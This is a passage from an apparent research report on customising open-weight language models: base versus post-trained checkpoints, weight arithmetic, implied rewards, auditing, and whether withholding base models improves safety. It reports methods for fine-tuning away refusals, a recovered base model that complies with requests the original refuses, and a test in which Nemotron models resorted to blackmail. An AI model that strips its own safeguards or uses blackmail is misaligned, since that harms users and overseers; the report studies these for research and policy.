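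Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that architecture and size correlate more strongly with success than the choice of starting checkpoint. Evidence from five small models can't establish this firmly, but the table supports it, since the three models respond very differently to the same treatment. So the schools should probably compare two or three model families before they worry about whether to start from the base model or the finished one.

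One could test this directly for values by training the base and finished checkpoints of one model on the same demonstrations and preference pairs, then comparing cost, damage to skills, and behaviour on questions not used in training. No one seems to have published such an experiment. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* comes close, covering 49 values, but it starts only from base models. Someone with both checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model could run a basic version in days.

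### Does reinforcement learning make the base route dearer?

If a growing share of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, anyone who starts again from the base model loses a growing share of what the developer paid for. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to rollouts, the model's attempts at each task, because hard tasks need very long ones.

Each step of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt and took about 1,500 seconds on 480 GPUs. That is about 200 GPU-hours, or $400 at $2 per GPU-hour, for one update to the weights. Five or six such steps cost as much as the whole 20-billion-token fine-tuning run calculated above.

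Thinking Machines Lab promotes its Inkling model for customisation. Raschka reports that the company collected more than 30 million rollouts and spent most of the model's post-training compute on reinforcement learning. Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the average reward on held-out reasoning tasks rose from 0.264 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.356 after reinforcement learning. Anyone outside the company who repeated only the supervised stage would miss that gain.

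At INTELLECT-3's rate, 30 million rollouts would take about 7,300 steps and 1.5 million GPU-hours. Inkling has 41 billion active weights, more than three times as many as INTELLECT-3, so the cost would be around $10 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, since it assumes similar rollout lengths and hardware. Even a third of that is far more than a school network or a library could afford, and spending it would not change the model's values.

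The amount of supervised training has grown as well. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes 16 fine-tuning runs, the best of which used 2.4 billion tokens. A year later, INTELLECT-3 used about 90 times as many tokens before any reinforcement learning. Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* adds another stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the model practises reasoning. The full process gave 3.2 times the average accuracy of reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model. Getting the best performance from a base model therefore seems to take more steps than it used to.

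Open training recipes remove much of the engineering work. Prime Intellect published its training software and practice tasks along with its model, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a model whose developers used open-source software for every stage, including reinforcement learning on AMD processors. A small team still needs the GPU-hours, but it no longer has to write the software that coordinates the GPUs.

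Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, saves more. Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so they got some of the benefit of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for the cost of supervised fine-tuning. Well-funded companies do this too, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

For someone changing values, though, distillation can bring in another developer's views, as Bhatia and colleagues found with chatbot data. A model made by fine-tuning Z.ai's base model on DeepSeek's conversations may end up with DeepSeek's opinions. The schools could limit this by keeping the borrowed mathematics and replacing or filtering the conversations, which may be a small share of the data. In the first round of INTELLECT-3's data, general chat and instruction following account for only 9 billion of the 217 billion tokens, or 4%, while mathematics, code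 and science account for about 204 billion. The schools would still need to test the result, since the Google DeepMind team found that filtering out examples of an unwanted trait often works poorly.

Training may also become more efficient. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. This worked on very early checkpoints, and it often matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If this holds for large models, developers who start from a base model might skip supervised fine-tuning when they train reasoning. They would still need demonstrations of any value that the base model rarely expresses.

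These replies show that any fixed level of skill is getting cheaper to reach, and that an outside party can now turn a base model into an assistant that would have been impressive two years ago. They don't show that the gap with the newest finished models is closing, because developers benefit from the same savings and spend them on more training. How much the gap matters depends on the job. The schools could skip most of the expensive reinforcement learning, because an assistant that explains Sabbath law doesn't need to win programming competitions, but a company that wants its own values in a coding agent would need much of it.

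### Which route suits which aim?

The finished model is the obvious starting point for a change of tone. The library might want shorter answers, less flattery and no exclamation marks. Training a small adapter for a few hours should be enough, and the library risks little if some of the old tone comes back.

The finished model is also usually the better starting point for changing refusals, because the party has a definite behaviour to change and can write examples of it. Hermes 4 14B shows that supervised training from a base model also works, but the resulting model is considerably less skilled. The base model becomes a more attractive starting point if the developer's refusals turn up in so many situations that the party can't find them all. Even then, the party should first check the base model for refusals, since a developer can train them into it too.

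The choice is less clear for political balance. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and finished versions of three models, using questions from a large American election survey. All three finished versions are near the position of strong Democrats. The base versions are near the political centre, except Llama 3.1 70B on the 2022 questions, where it is between weak and strong Democrats. This seems to favour starting from the base, but some of the apparent moderation may be noise, because a model that answers survey questions almost at random would also average out near the centre. The library also wants a balanced account in each answer, which the finished model is often already trained to give.

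The case for starting from the base model is strongest when the goal is a range of answers. The council that wants answers in proportion to its residents' opinions needs the variety that post-training tends to remove, and in the invented assisted-dying example the base model began much closer to the target. If the council only wants to simulate survey responses, it can also skip much of the expensive post-training. Building a full assistant that keeps this variety is harder.

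The choice between the base model and the finished one is hardest when the aim is a coherent doctrine. The schools want Jewish law to govern the answer about fertility treatment even though no demonstration mentions fertility treatment, and the ship experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that training on documents about a doctrine helps with such cases. The natural time for this training is before the model learns to be an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts short reflections, meant to build a consistent character, into the pretraining text. Doing this in mid-training took about 1,900 GPU-hours for a 3-billion-weight model, compared with 6,300 for a full pretraining run. A finished model can also train on documents, but plain text may weaken its conversational habits. Sivapiran and Uddin cite earlier work in which continued pretraining made instruction-tuned models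 forget how to follow instructions.

The schools don't have to choose a checkpoint in advance, because their demonstrations, preference pairs and test questions will work with either one. Once those exist, training an adapter on the finished model costs very little, so they can try that first. If the assistant then handles the fertility question well, they avoid the cost of post-training a base model. If it keeps returning to the developer's position, they can train the base model on the same examples, provided the developer has published one.

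## What can be done with both checkpoints, and can a missing base model be reconstructed?

With a paired release, the schools can train the base model on their doctrine, then add the developer's post-training by arithmetic on the weights, with no further training. Outsiders can also compare the two checkpoints to estimate what the post-training rewarded. If the developer withholds the base model, outsiders can only approximate it, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how close the approximations come.

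### Adding the developer's post-training back

The sum, for every weight in the model, is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned base}} + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the finished model, and 0.48 in the base model after the schools have trained it. The developer's post-training added 0.03, so the schools can add 0.03 to 0.48 and get 0.51. They can also add the change from their own training, −0.02, to the finished model's 0.53, which gives the same result. If the schools use an adapter, they can do the second calculation by training the adapter on the base model and attaching it to the finished one.

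Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used this method to make a Chinese-speaking assistant. They trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's chat model and its base. GPT-4 rated the result 7.03 out of 10 on 80 questions, against 6.13 for a version they fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses instead. A version with both the fine-tuning and the added difference scored 7.37.

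The method also works between versions of a model. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added Llama 3's post-training to the newer Llama 3.1 base. In the 70-billion-weight model, this raised the score on one tool-use test from 13.3 to 82.9 without any training. Across twelve tests, the hybrid and the old Llama 3 assistant both reached about 95% of the average score of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant, so at this size the arithmetic mostly preserved the old post-training and gained little from the new base. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues) reports a better result at 8 billion weights, where the hybrid beat Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant at following instructions.

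Adapters can work badly on a checkpoint other than their own, but a base model and its finished version are unusually close. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measure the gap as

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{post}}|}{\sum |W_{\text{base}}| + \sum |W_{\text{post}}|}$$

which is 0 for identical weights. They get 0.016 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.03 for the pairs they studied. Cao and colleagues also found that when two post-training runs share little data, their weight differences point in nearly unrelated directions. That may be why the changes can be added without interfering much.

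All of this requires checkpoints with a common ancestor. Cao and colleagues require the same architecture and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. But these aren't enough if the models come from separate pretraining runs, because two networks that learn the same thing usually store it in different places.

### Is it better than training the finished model directly?

Wu and colleagues tested this for skills. They used 2,000 general instruction examples either to train the finished model directly or to train its base and add the resulting weight change to the finished model. They averaged the scores over 19 benchmarks.

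| Model | Finished model, untouched | Trained directly | Trained through the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Training through the base takes the same compute as direct training and does better in every row, though by only 0.2 points for the last two models. The advantage is larger for Qwen3, which direct training damaged. At the start of training on Qwen3 8B, the finished model's loss on the new examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and the initial push on its weights was more than three times as large. *How2Everything* (2026) reports a similar contrast with how-to instructions. Training on them lowered the finished Olmo 3 7B's score on the study's own test from 30.2 to 22.1, but raised the base model's from 24.9 to 26.1.

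The most relevant evidence on values comes from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). They used the method, which they call grafting, to install four behaviours, including concern for animal welfare and a habit of self-promotion. They trained on synthetic documents describing an AI with the intended behaviour. The table gives averages over the four behaviours, on scales of 0 to 100.

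| Measure | Qwen3 14B: untouched / direct / through the base | Llama 3.3 70B: untouched / direct / through the base |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the intended behaviour | 24.5 / 60.9 / 53.6 | 27.2 / 74.6 / 42.5 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 / 33.4 / 44.5 | 84.8 / 41.6 / 73.3 |
| Separates real from made-up things | 87.4 / 31.4 / 69.7 | 78.0 / 22.6 / 66.1 |
| Ability and tool use | 80.7 / 75.1 / 77.6 | 78.6 / 72.7 / 72.8 |

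"Decisiveness" is how far the model's choices between pairs of options are from a coin toss. Training on documents about invented companies and products also has a side effect, shown in the third row, of making the model rate other things that don't exist as more likely to be real. After direct training, Qwen3 14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after training through the base and 1% before either kind of training.

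Training through the base therefore did much less collateral damage, but it also had a weaker effect. In Llama, it changed behaviour only about a third as much as direct training did. Some of the reduced damage could come from changing the model less. Nutter and colleagues checked this with false facts in Qwen3 14B by stopping direct training when the model believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did. Decisiveness was then 33 for direct training and 60 for grafting, so weaker training can't explain most of the difference.

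Their experiment with Olmo 3 32B shows why the base matters. They trained adapters on checkpoints from several stages of the model's development and applied each adapter to the other checkpoints. The adapter from before post-training left preferences intact on every later checkpoint. Adapters from the supervised fine-tuning, DPO or final checkpoints reduced decisiveness on the final Instruct model from 61 to between 32 and 44. A developer that published only an intermediate post-training checkpoint would not give outsiders the same advantage.

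For the schools, the most interesting result is about the order of training. Nutter and colleagues took published checkpoints of the 120-billion-weight Nemotron Super, some of which had been trained on documents about an AI constitution (a written statement of the values a model should have) before post-training. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, those models did so 32.5% of the time after post-training, compared with 45% for models without the documents. When the researchers instead added the constitutional update after post-training, the rate was 0.2%. So if the schools train a base model on commentaries and then build an assistant from it, their own later training may undo much of what the model learned of the doctrine. Adding the doctrine last avoids that. But nobody trained the updated model any further, so it isn't known whether its values would survive later training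 on, for example, algebra lessons.

Documents also seem to transfer better than conversations. Nutter and colleagues used chats containing bad medical advice as training data. Direct training made the model misbehave on 15% of unrelated questions, but the grafted version hardly misbehaved until they tripled the strength of the update. Wu and colleagues' instruction examples did transfer at normal strength, although the gains they were looking for were only a few points. To reduce this kind of mismatch, *GIFT* (2026) uses the finished model's confidence in each token to weight the base model's training. The schools would probably do best to graft an adapter trained on commentaries and rulings, then check whether they still need conversational demonstrations.

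### The developer's values come too

The weight difference contains everything post-training changed. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the conventionally fine-tuned Chinese model gave unsafe replies to 66% of prompts about insults. Adding Meta's weight difference reduced that to 7.5%, although nobody had trained the model on refusals in Chinese. The weight difference also made models more likely to answer in English, and one Chinese model that received it answered only 20.9% of safety prompts in Chinese.

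Adding half the weight difference fixed the language problem in that model but raised unsafe replies about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. A single strength setting can't keep the refusals while dropping the English, or keep the reasoning while dropping the opinions. The best setting also varies between projects. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik assistant that worked best when its developers blended its weights with about 20% of Google's finished Gemma 3.

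The assisted-dying example, in which post-training raised the share of balanced answers from 50% to 95%, gives a rough idea of how this would affect the council, the library and the schools. If adding weight changes had the same effect as adding changes in log-probability, which is only approximately true at best, then

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{tuned base}} \times \frac{p_{\text{post}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

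Each organisation trains the base until it matches its target exactly, then adds the developer's post-training.

| Organisation | Tuned base (yes / balanced / no) | After adding the developer's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3 / 93 / 4 |
| Library | 5 / 90 / 5 | 0.2 / 99.4 / 0.4 |
| Schools | 1 / 4 / 95 | 0.3 / 35 / 65 |

The library gets what it wants. The schools get most of what they want, but the model still gives a balanced answer about a third of the time, so they would need some direct training afterwards. The council gets almost nothing it wants, because its target was close to the base model's varied answers and the developer's post-training removes that variety just as it did the first time. The council could overcorrect by training the base model to say yes about 80% of the time, but it would need a different correction for every question.

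So the method suits parties that want the developer's skills and can tolerate most of the developer's values. It doesn't suit distributional pluralism. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a way to check this in real models. It scales the weight difference in steps from zero to 1.25 times its normal size and tests how well the model samples from a given distribution at each step.

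### What did post-training reward?

Someone who has both checkpoints can also work backwards from the change in probabilities to the preferences that would explain it. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty for departing from the starting checkpoint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

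If training reaches the best possible solution, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the implied reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ comes from the rescaling. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt but differs between prompts, so the formula can rank answers to one prompt but can't compare rewards across prompts. The same relationship underlies DPO, which was introduced in a 2023 paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

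For the assisted-dying example, with $\beta = 1$ and the constant left out:

| Answer | Base | Post-trained | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 2% | −2.71 |
| Balanced | 50% | 95% | 0.64 |
| No | 20% | 3% | −1.90 |

As expected, post-training favoured the balanced answer. It also favoured "no" over "yes" by 0.81, which can't be learned from the finished model alone. The base model answered "yes" one and a half times as often as "no", and post-training reversed that ratio. The finished model's 2% for "yes" and 3% for "no" look almost even-handed, but a library worried about bias would want to know about the shift, since the lean might show up more strongly if a user pressed for a verdict.

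The size of the rewards depends on $\beta$, which is usually unknown. At $\beta = 0.1$, every reward would be a tenth as large, though the ranking would be the same. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a single run of reinforcement learning that starts from the base model and reaches the optimum. Real post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. Preference optimisation then penalises departures from the fine-tuned checkpoint rather than from the base, and some newer reinforcement learning methods drop the penalty. The implied reward is therefore better read as a summary of how post-training changed the model than as a reward the developer specified.

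Intermediate checkpoints help, because the change splits exactly into one term per stage:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}$$

With Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5, a researcher could check whether the model acquired a preference for "no" during training on demonstrations or later. Only the terms for the later stages can reasonably be called rewards.

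The two checkpoints can also be compared token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) takes text written by reinforcement-learned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compares their next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that the base model's uncertainty predicts where the base and reinforcement-learned models will differ most, scoring up to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But none of the methods the researchers tried with the base model alone could supply the token to use at those positions, so they needed the reinforcement-learned model for that.

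### Auditing a model before and after post-training

An auditor who has only the finished model can describe its behaviour but can't tell how much of it the developer added. With both checkpoints, the auditor can ask each the same questions, though matching the prompts is difficult. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) report that a base model scored 0.68 on a fact-listing task and its finished version scored 0.57. They attribute the drop to the change in the weights, but they used text completion for the base model and a chat interface for the finished one. By contrast, on Plečko and colleagues' benchmark of American population statistics, finished models did at least as well overall as their base models in every family. They had to leave Phi-4 out of the comparison because Microsoft had not released its base model.

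An auditor can also find the tokens where two models' predictions differ most and sample how each model would continue, a method tested in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). The paper's examples are about formatting, such as whether a model writes headings or bold text. An audit of values therefore needs to include questions about values as well as a search for the largest differences.

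Comparing the insides of the two models requires even more care. One method trains a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that reconstructs the activations of both models at once. A feature that helps to reconstruct the chat model but has no weight in the base model's half looks like something post-training created. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that most of these "chat-only" features suffer from flaws in the usual training method. In some cases the base model has the same feature, but the dictionary describes it with other entries. The researchers replace the usual penalty, which pushes entries towards zero, with a rule that keeps only the most active features for each sample. Without this change, an auditor could easily conclude that post-training created a concept the base model already had.

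When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often seem to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) looked for these backups in base and post-trained versions of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. It used identical prompts and measurements, and only items that each checkpoint could answer correctly, so post-training was the only difference. The same components acted as backups in the base models, so post-training didn't create the mechanism. It did strengthen the effect in Qwen and Mistral, and it made two components that had worked weakly against the model's answer work clearly against it. The study didn't examine values, but the same design would work for them. An auditor could look for whatever makes a model refuse to take sides and check whether it was already in the base model.

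### Did gpt-oss-20b get its base model back?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, published a version called gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he trained OpenAI's finished model slightly further so that it would continue ordinary text again instead of reasoning and answering. Morris's version produced more varied text than OpenAI's and complied with requests that OpenAI's refuses.

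Morris said he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not its weights. Even that is a strong claim, since nobody outside OpenAI can compare his model with the original base model, and he might instead have taught an assistant to imitate web pages.

Some evidence suggests that a base model can be at least partly recovered. Morris's adapted model could reproduce three of the six book excerpts he tried. Such brief training on other text is unlikely to have taught it those excerpts, so they probably survived from pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a small finished Llama model can still generate text resembling its pretraining data. Ji and colleagues' spring account of post-training would also predict that a little training on ordinary text moves a model some way back toward its base.

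But knowledge is what post-training was least likely to remove, so memorised passages don't show whether the model's opinions have returned to their old proportions. Some assistant behaviour also remained. When a prompt was laid out as a conversation, the adapted model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot, and it could still reason when given the original chat format. A model like this could write convincing forum posts about assisted dying and still take a balanced position far more often than OpenAI's real base model would.

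A paired release would make it possible to find out. A researcher could take a finished model whose base is public, such as Olmo 3, adapt it in the same way without using the base, and then compare the result with the real base. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one suitable measurement, which runs a fixed batch of neutral text through two checkpoints and computes the divergence between their predictions. The researcher would also need value questions and kinds of text that the adaptation didn't use, because a model that had only learned to imitate web pages would do well on web pages. A simple score is the share of the original gap that the adaptation closed:

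$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}},\, p_{\text{adapted}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}},\, p_{\text{post}})}$$

Suppose the adapted model answers yes to the assisted-dying question 15% of the time, gives a balanced answer 75% of the time and answers no 10% of the time. The divergence falls from 0.87 to 0.14 nats, so $R$ is 83%. But the model answers yes only half as often as the real base model, so much of the developer's influence could remain even when the score is high. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) defines a similar recoverability score and argues that only weights functionally identical to the original ones guarantee an exact return to the original behaviour.

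No one seems to have published this test. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try his approach on finished models such as Qwen's. Those models would have suited the test, since Alibaba has published many of their base models.

### Substitutes for a missing base model

The base may already be public under another name. Wu and colleagues' measure $\sigma$ offers a quick check. For two unrelated sets of weights with the same spread, it should come out at around 0.7, compared with less than 0.03 for the real pairs they studied. An outsider could use it to see whether Moonshot AI built Kimi-K2-Thinking on the base model it published in July 2025, provided the low-precision storage of the newer weights didn't blur the result too much. (Researchers have also worked out a model's earlier weights from several adapter-tuned versions of it, as *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative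 Models* (2024) reports, but doing this with public adaptations of gpt-oss would only lead back to OpenAI's finished model.)

Failing that, an outside party can use another developer's base model, which is a real base model with a known, or at least better-known, history. For the council, which mainly needs varied answers and a lot of survey data, Olmo 3 Base may work as well as the missing one. But it doesn't come with the finished model's skills. The difference between the finished model's weights and its base's can't be computed without the missing base, and it wouldn't fit the other network anyway, so the outside party has to pay for its own post-training.

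Another developer's model is also a poor baseline for an audit. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of gpt-oss-20b with those of a Qwen3 model distilled from a DeepSeek model. This can reveal differences between the two assistants but not their cause, because the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and post-training. If gpt-oss-20b is more guarded about politics, we can't tell from the comparison whether OpenAI's post-training made it so.

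A model like gpt-oss-20b-base might work for weight arithmetic. The schools could train it on their doctrine and add the resulting weight change to OpenAI's finished model, since the weights would certainly match in shape. It is unclear whether this would preserve the model's preferences. In Nutter and colleagues' Olmo experiment, only the adapter trained on a checkpoint from before post-training had that advantage, and an adapted gpt-oss has been through all of OpenAI's post-training, even if it no longer behaves like a post-trained model. Someone could test this cheaply on a model with a published base.

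The remaining option is to continue pretraining the finished model for a long time, in the hope of removing the developer's values. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although their goal was to build a better Chinese assistant. They continued pretraining both the Llama 2 base model and Meta's finished chat model on Traditional Chinese text, then fine-tuned both on Chinese prompts and responses.

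| Measure | Started from the base | Started from the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, after continued pretraining | 8% | 4% |
| Unsafe replies about insults, after fine-tuning too | 66% | 13% |
| Unsafe replies about crime, after fine-tuning too | 37.5% | 14.5% |
| Answer quality out of 10, after fine-tuning too | 6.13 | 6.46 |

Much of Meta's post-training remained after billions of tokens of continued pretraining, followed by fine-tuning. The model that started as an assistant was still much less likely to produce unsafe replies, even in a language that Meta's post-training had barely covered. However, it had lost some useful abilities. It scored below the 7.37 that the researchers got by fine-tuning the base route and adding the weight difference, and in one conversation it failed to follow an instruction from an earlier turn.

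This seems to conflict with the findings that a few hundred examples can undo thousands, probably because those examples directly contradicted the earlier training, whereas Chinese news and encyclopaedia articles contain little about whether to help someone write an insult. Continued pretraining on general text is therefore a slow way to remove values, and it can damage conversational skill before the values are gone. On the earlier assumptions, training a model of this size on 3.1 billion tokens would take about 170 GPU-hours and cost about $340, and the schools could afford ten times as much. But without the original base model for comparison, they would have no direct way to tell when they had trained for long enough.

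## Why do some developers keep the base model back, and does that make a release safer?

Microsoft has cited safety as a reason for withholding a base model, while other developers that withheld theirs have given no reason. Withholding a base model probably helps a little against offensive output and casual misuse. It helps much less against a capable attacker, who can start from the post-trained model instead. Removing hazardous text from the pretraining data looks like better protection against dangerous knowledge, and it applies to both the base model and the assistant.

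### What have developers said?

The clearest stated reason for keeping a base model back comes from a member of Microsoft's team, writing about Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. They replied in mrfakename's Hugging Face thread *Base model* that releasing the base "becomes difficult because of safety guidelines", and that without post-training the model "can say unwanted things". Microsoft had no final plans at that point.

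Plečko and colleagues also attribute the decision to safety, citing the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). But that report's safety section is about the finished model and doesn't discuss withholding the base. The Hugging Face reply is therefore better evidence, although it is one person's informal comment rather than company policy.

In two threads, Microsoft gave no reason for keeping a base model back. When the user rombodawg asked about Phi-3 in *Why no base models?*, the company answered that it was "not ready to release the base model". In a thread titled *base model*, it said it had no plan to release one for Phi-4-mini. When ehartford requested base model weights from the Chinese developer MiniMax in another thread titled *base model*, the company replied, "We don't have this plan at the moment". A company might give such an answer because it was worried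 about safety, wanted to protect its business, or had no one with time to prepare the files.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get around refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. This is a reason for caution about publishing any weights, but OpenAI still published the post-trained weights. It may have kept the base model private for the same reason, but that is an inference.

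### The safety case for withholding

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, though it may have picked up some refusals from its pretraining data. A developer that publishes one therefore releases the model's knowledge without the usual safeguards, and can't take it back. How much this matters depends on whether the worry is offensive output or deliberate misuse.

The Microsoft reply seems to refer to offensive output. Someone might connect a base model to a customer service page without realising that it can continue an angry message with something worse. Withholding the base model prevents such accidents fairly well, since people who download only the finished model get its safeguards by default. Abdin and colleagues explain that Microsoft did Phi-4's safety alignment in post-training, which the base model has not been through. Microsoft added further rounds of this training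 when its red team (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour) found problems.

But Phi-4's base may be tamer than most. Synthetic text made up 40% of its pretraining mix, while rewritten web pages and ordinary filtered web pages made up 15% each. The synthetic text was partly meant to put facts from places like web forums into a chatbot's style, so that the model could recall them more easily in conversation. A participant in the Phi-4 thread doubted that the model has a "real base model", because even a version without reinforcement learning would behave somewhat like an assistant. If so, Phi-4's base is less likely to rant than one trained mostly on raw web pages, but it would also be less useful to the Orthodox schools, which want a starting point with few assistant habits.

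Keeping the base model private may add little protection against deliberate misuse, because outsiders can train away the safeguards in any published weights.

Withholding the base model plausibly deters some people, even if it adds only a modest amount of work. Someone who is acting on impulse or knows nothing about training models may give up after a refusal, which is a good reason to train refusals into published assistants. But only one person has to do this work, because anyone who alters a model can upload the result for others to download, as Morris did with gpt-oss-20b-base.

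It's also doubtful that most people seeking harmful help would want a base model, because turning one into a capable assistant takes far more computing than altering a finished model. So for many kinds of misuse, releasing only the post-trained weights already gives people the more useful checkpoint.

Withholding a base model may make it harder to mass-produce convincing text. Assistants tend to sound alike, whereas a base model can imitate many kinds of people. That would help someone who wanted to fill a town forum with invented residents arguing about assisted dying, and an assistant altered to comply might still write in its usual voice. But a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do. One developer's decision to withhold its base probably changes little, because Moonshot AI, Meta and others have already published large base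 models that could do the same job.

### Do worst-case tests support withholding?

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even a version fine-tuned for those purposes was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rates below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the post-trained weights.

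OpenAI showed a draft of the assessment to the AI evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI still made the final judgement about its own model.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable to release even if a skilled attacker removes its refusals and improves it. If that judgment is right, it weakens the safety case for withholding its base model. The base model has the same pretraining and none of the skills from post-training, so it should add little further risk in biology or cybersecurity. This isn't certain, because the researchers altered the finished model, and the base model might respond differently to the same effort. The assessment also didn't cover offensive text or fake forum posts.

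In the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab reports testing its open model, Inkling, both in its ordinary form and in versions with refusals suppressed. It found no material increase in risk beyond what other open-weight models already allow. The company also advises people who deploy Inkling to add their own filters and not depend on refusals alone. Given these findings and this advice, it would be hard for the company to argue that Inkling's base model has to stay private because it lacks refusals.

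Both conclusions depend on which other open models were available. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, two strong open models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to its comparison, and their results supported its view that gpt-oss wouldn't advance the state of the art in hazardous biology by much. A model far ahead of every other open model could fail a test like this. Its post-trained weights would then be dangerous too, and the developer would have good reason to withhold both those and the base model.

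### Can developers make the base model itself safer?

Developers can also remove hazardous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compared them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

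The filter has two stages. A program first checks every document against a list of keywords and passes about 91% without further review. A small classifier then checks whether the rest are about the hazardous subject. The researchers built one model with a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the keyword check, which came to 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. Another model used the classifier during mid-training only, which reduced the share removed at that stage to 5%. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training, although the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100 processors.

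The filtered models did much worse on tests of the hazardous subject but no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand.

The researchers did no formal instruction tuning, so the protection was in something close to a base model. A developer that filters this way could publish its base model with less worry about dangerous biology, and the schools could train their own values into it without restoring the missing knowledge. The library's assistant might be worse at answering questions about viruses, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. But the filter wouldn't give the model a view on assisted dying. Developers usually train refusals in the same post-training that gives the model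 their tone and opinions, which makes it much harder to keep the safeguard and drop the rest.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some extra protection, but none of the defences held up against the strongest attacks in the study.

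It isn't clear how well the result applies to larger models. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the main test, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data. The attacks also used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the text the models had trained on, so a bigger effort might succeed. And a developer can't apply the filter to an existing base model without pretraining it again.

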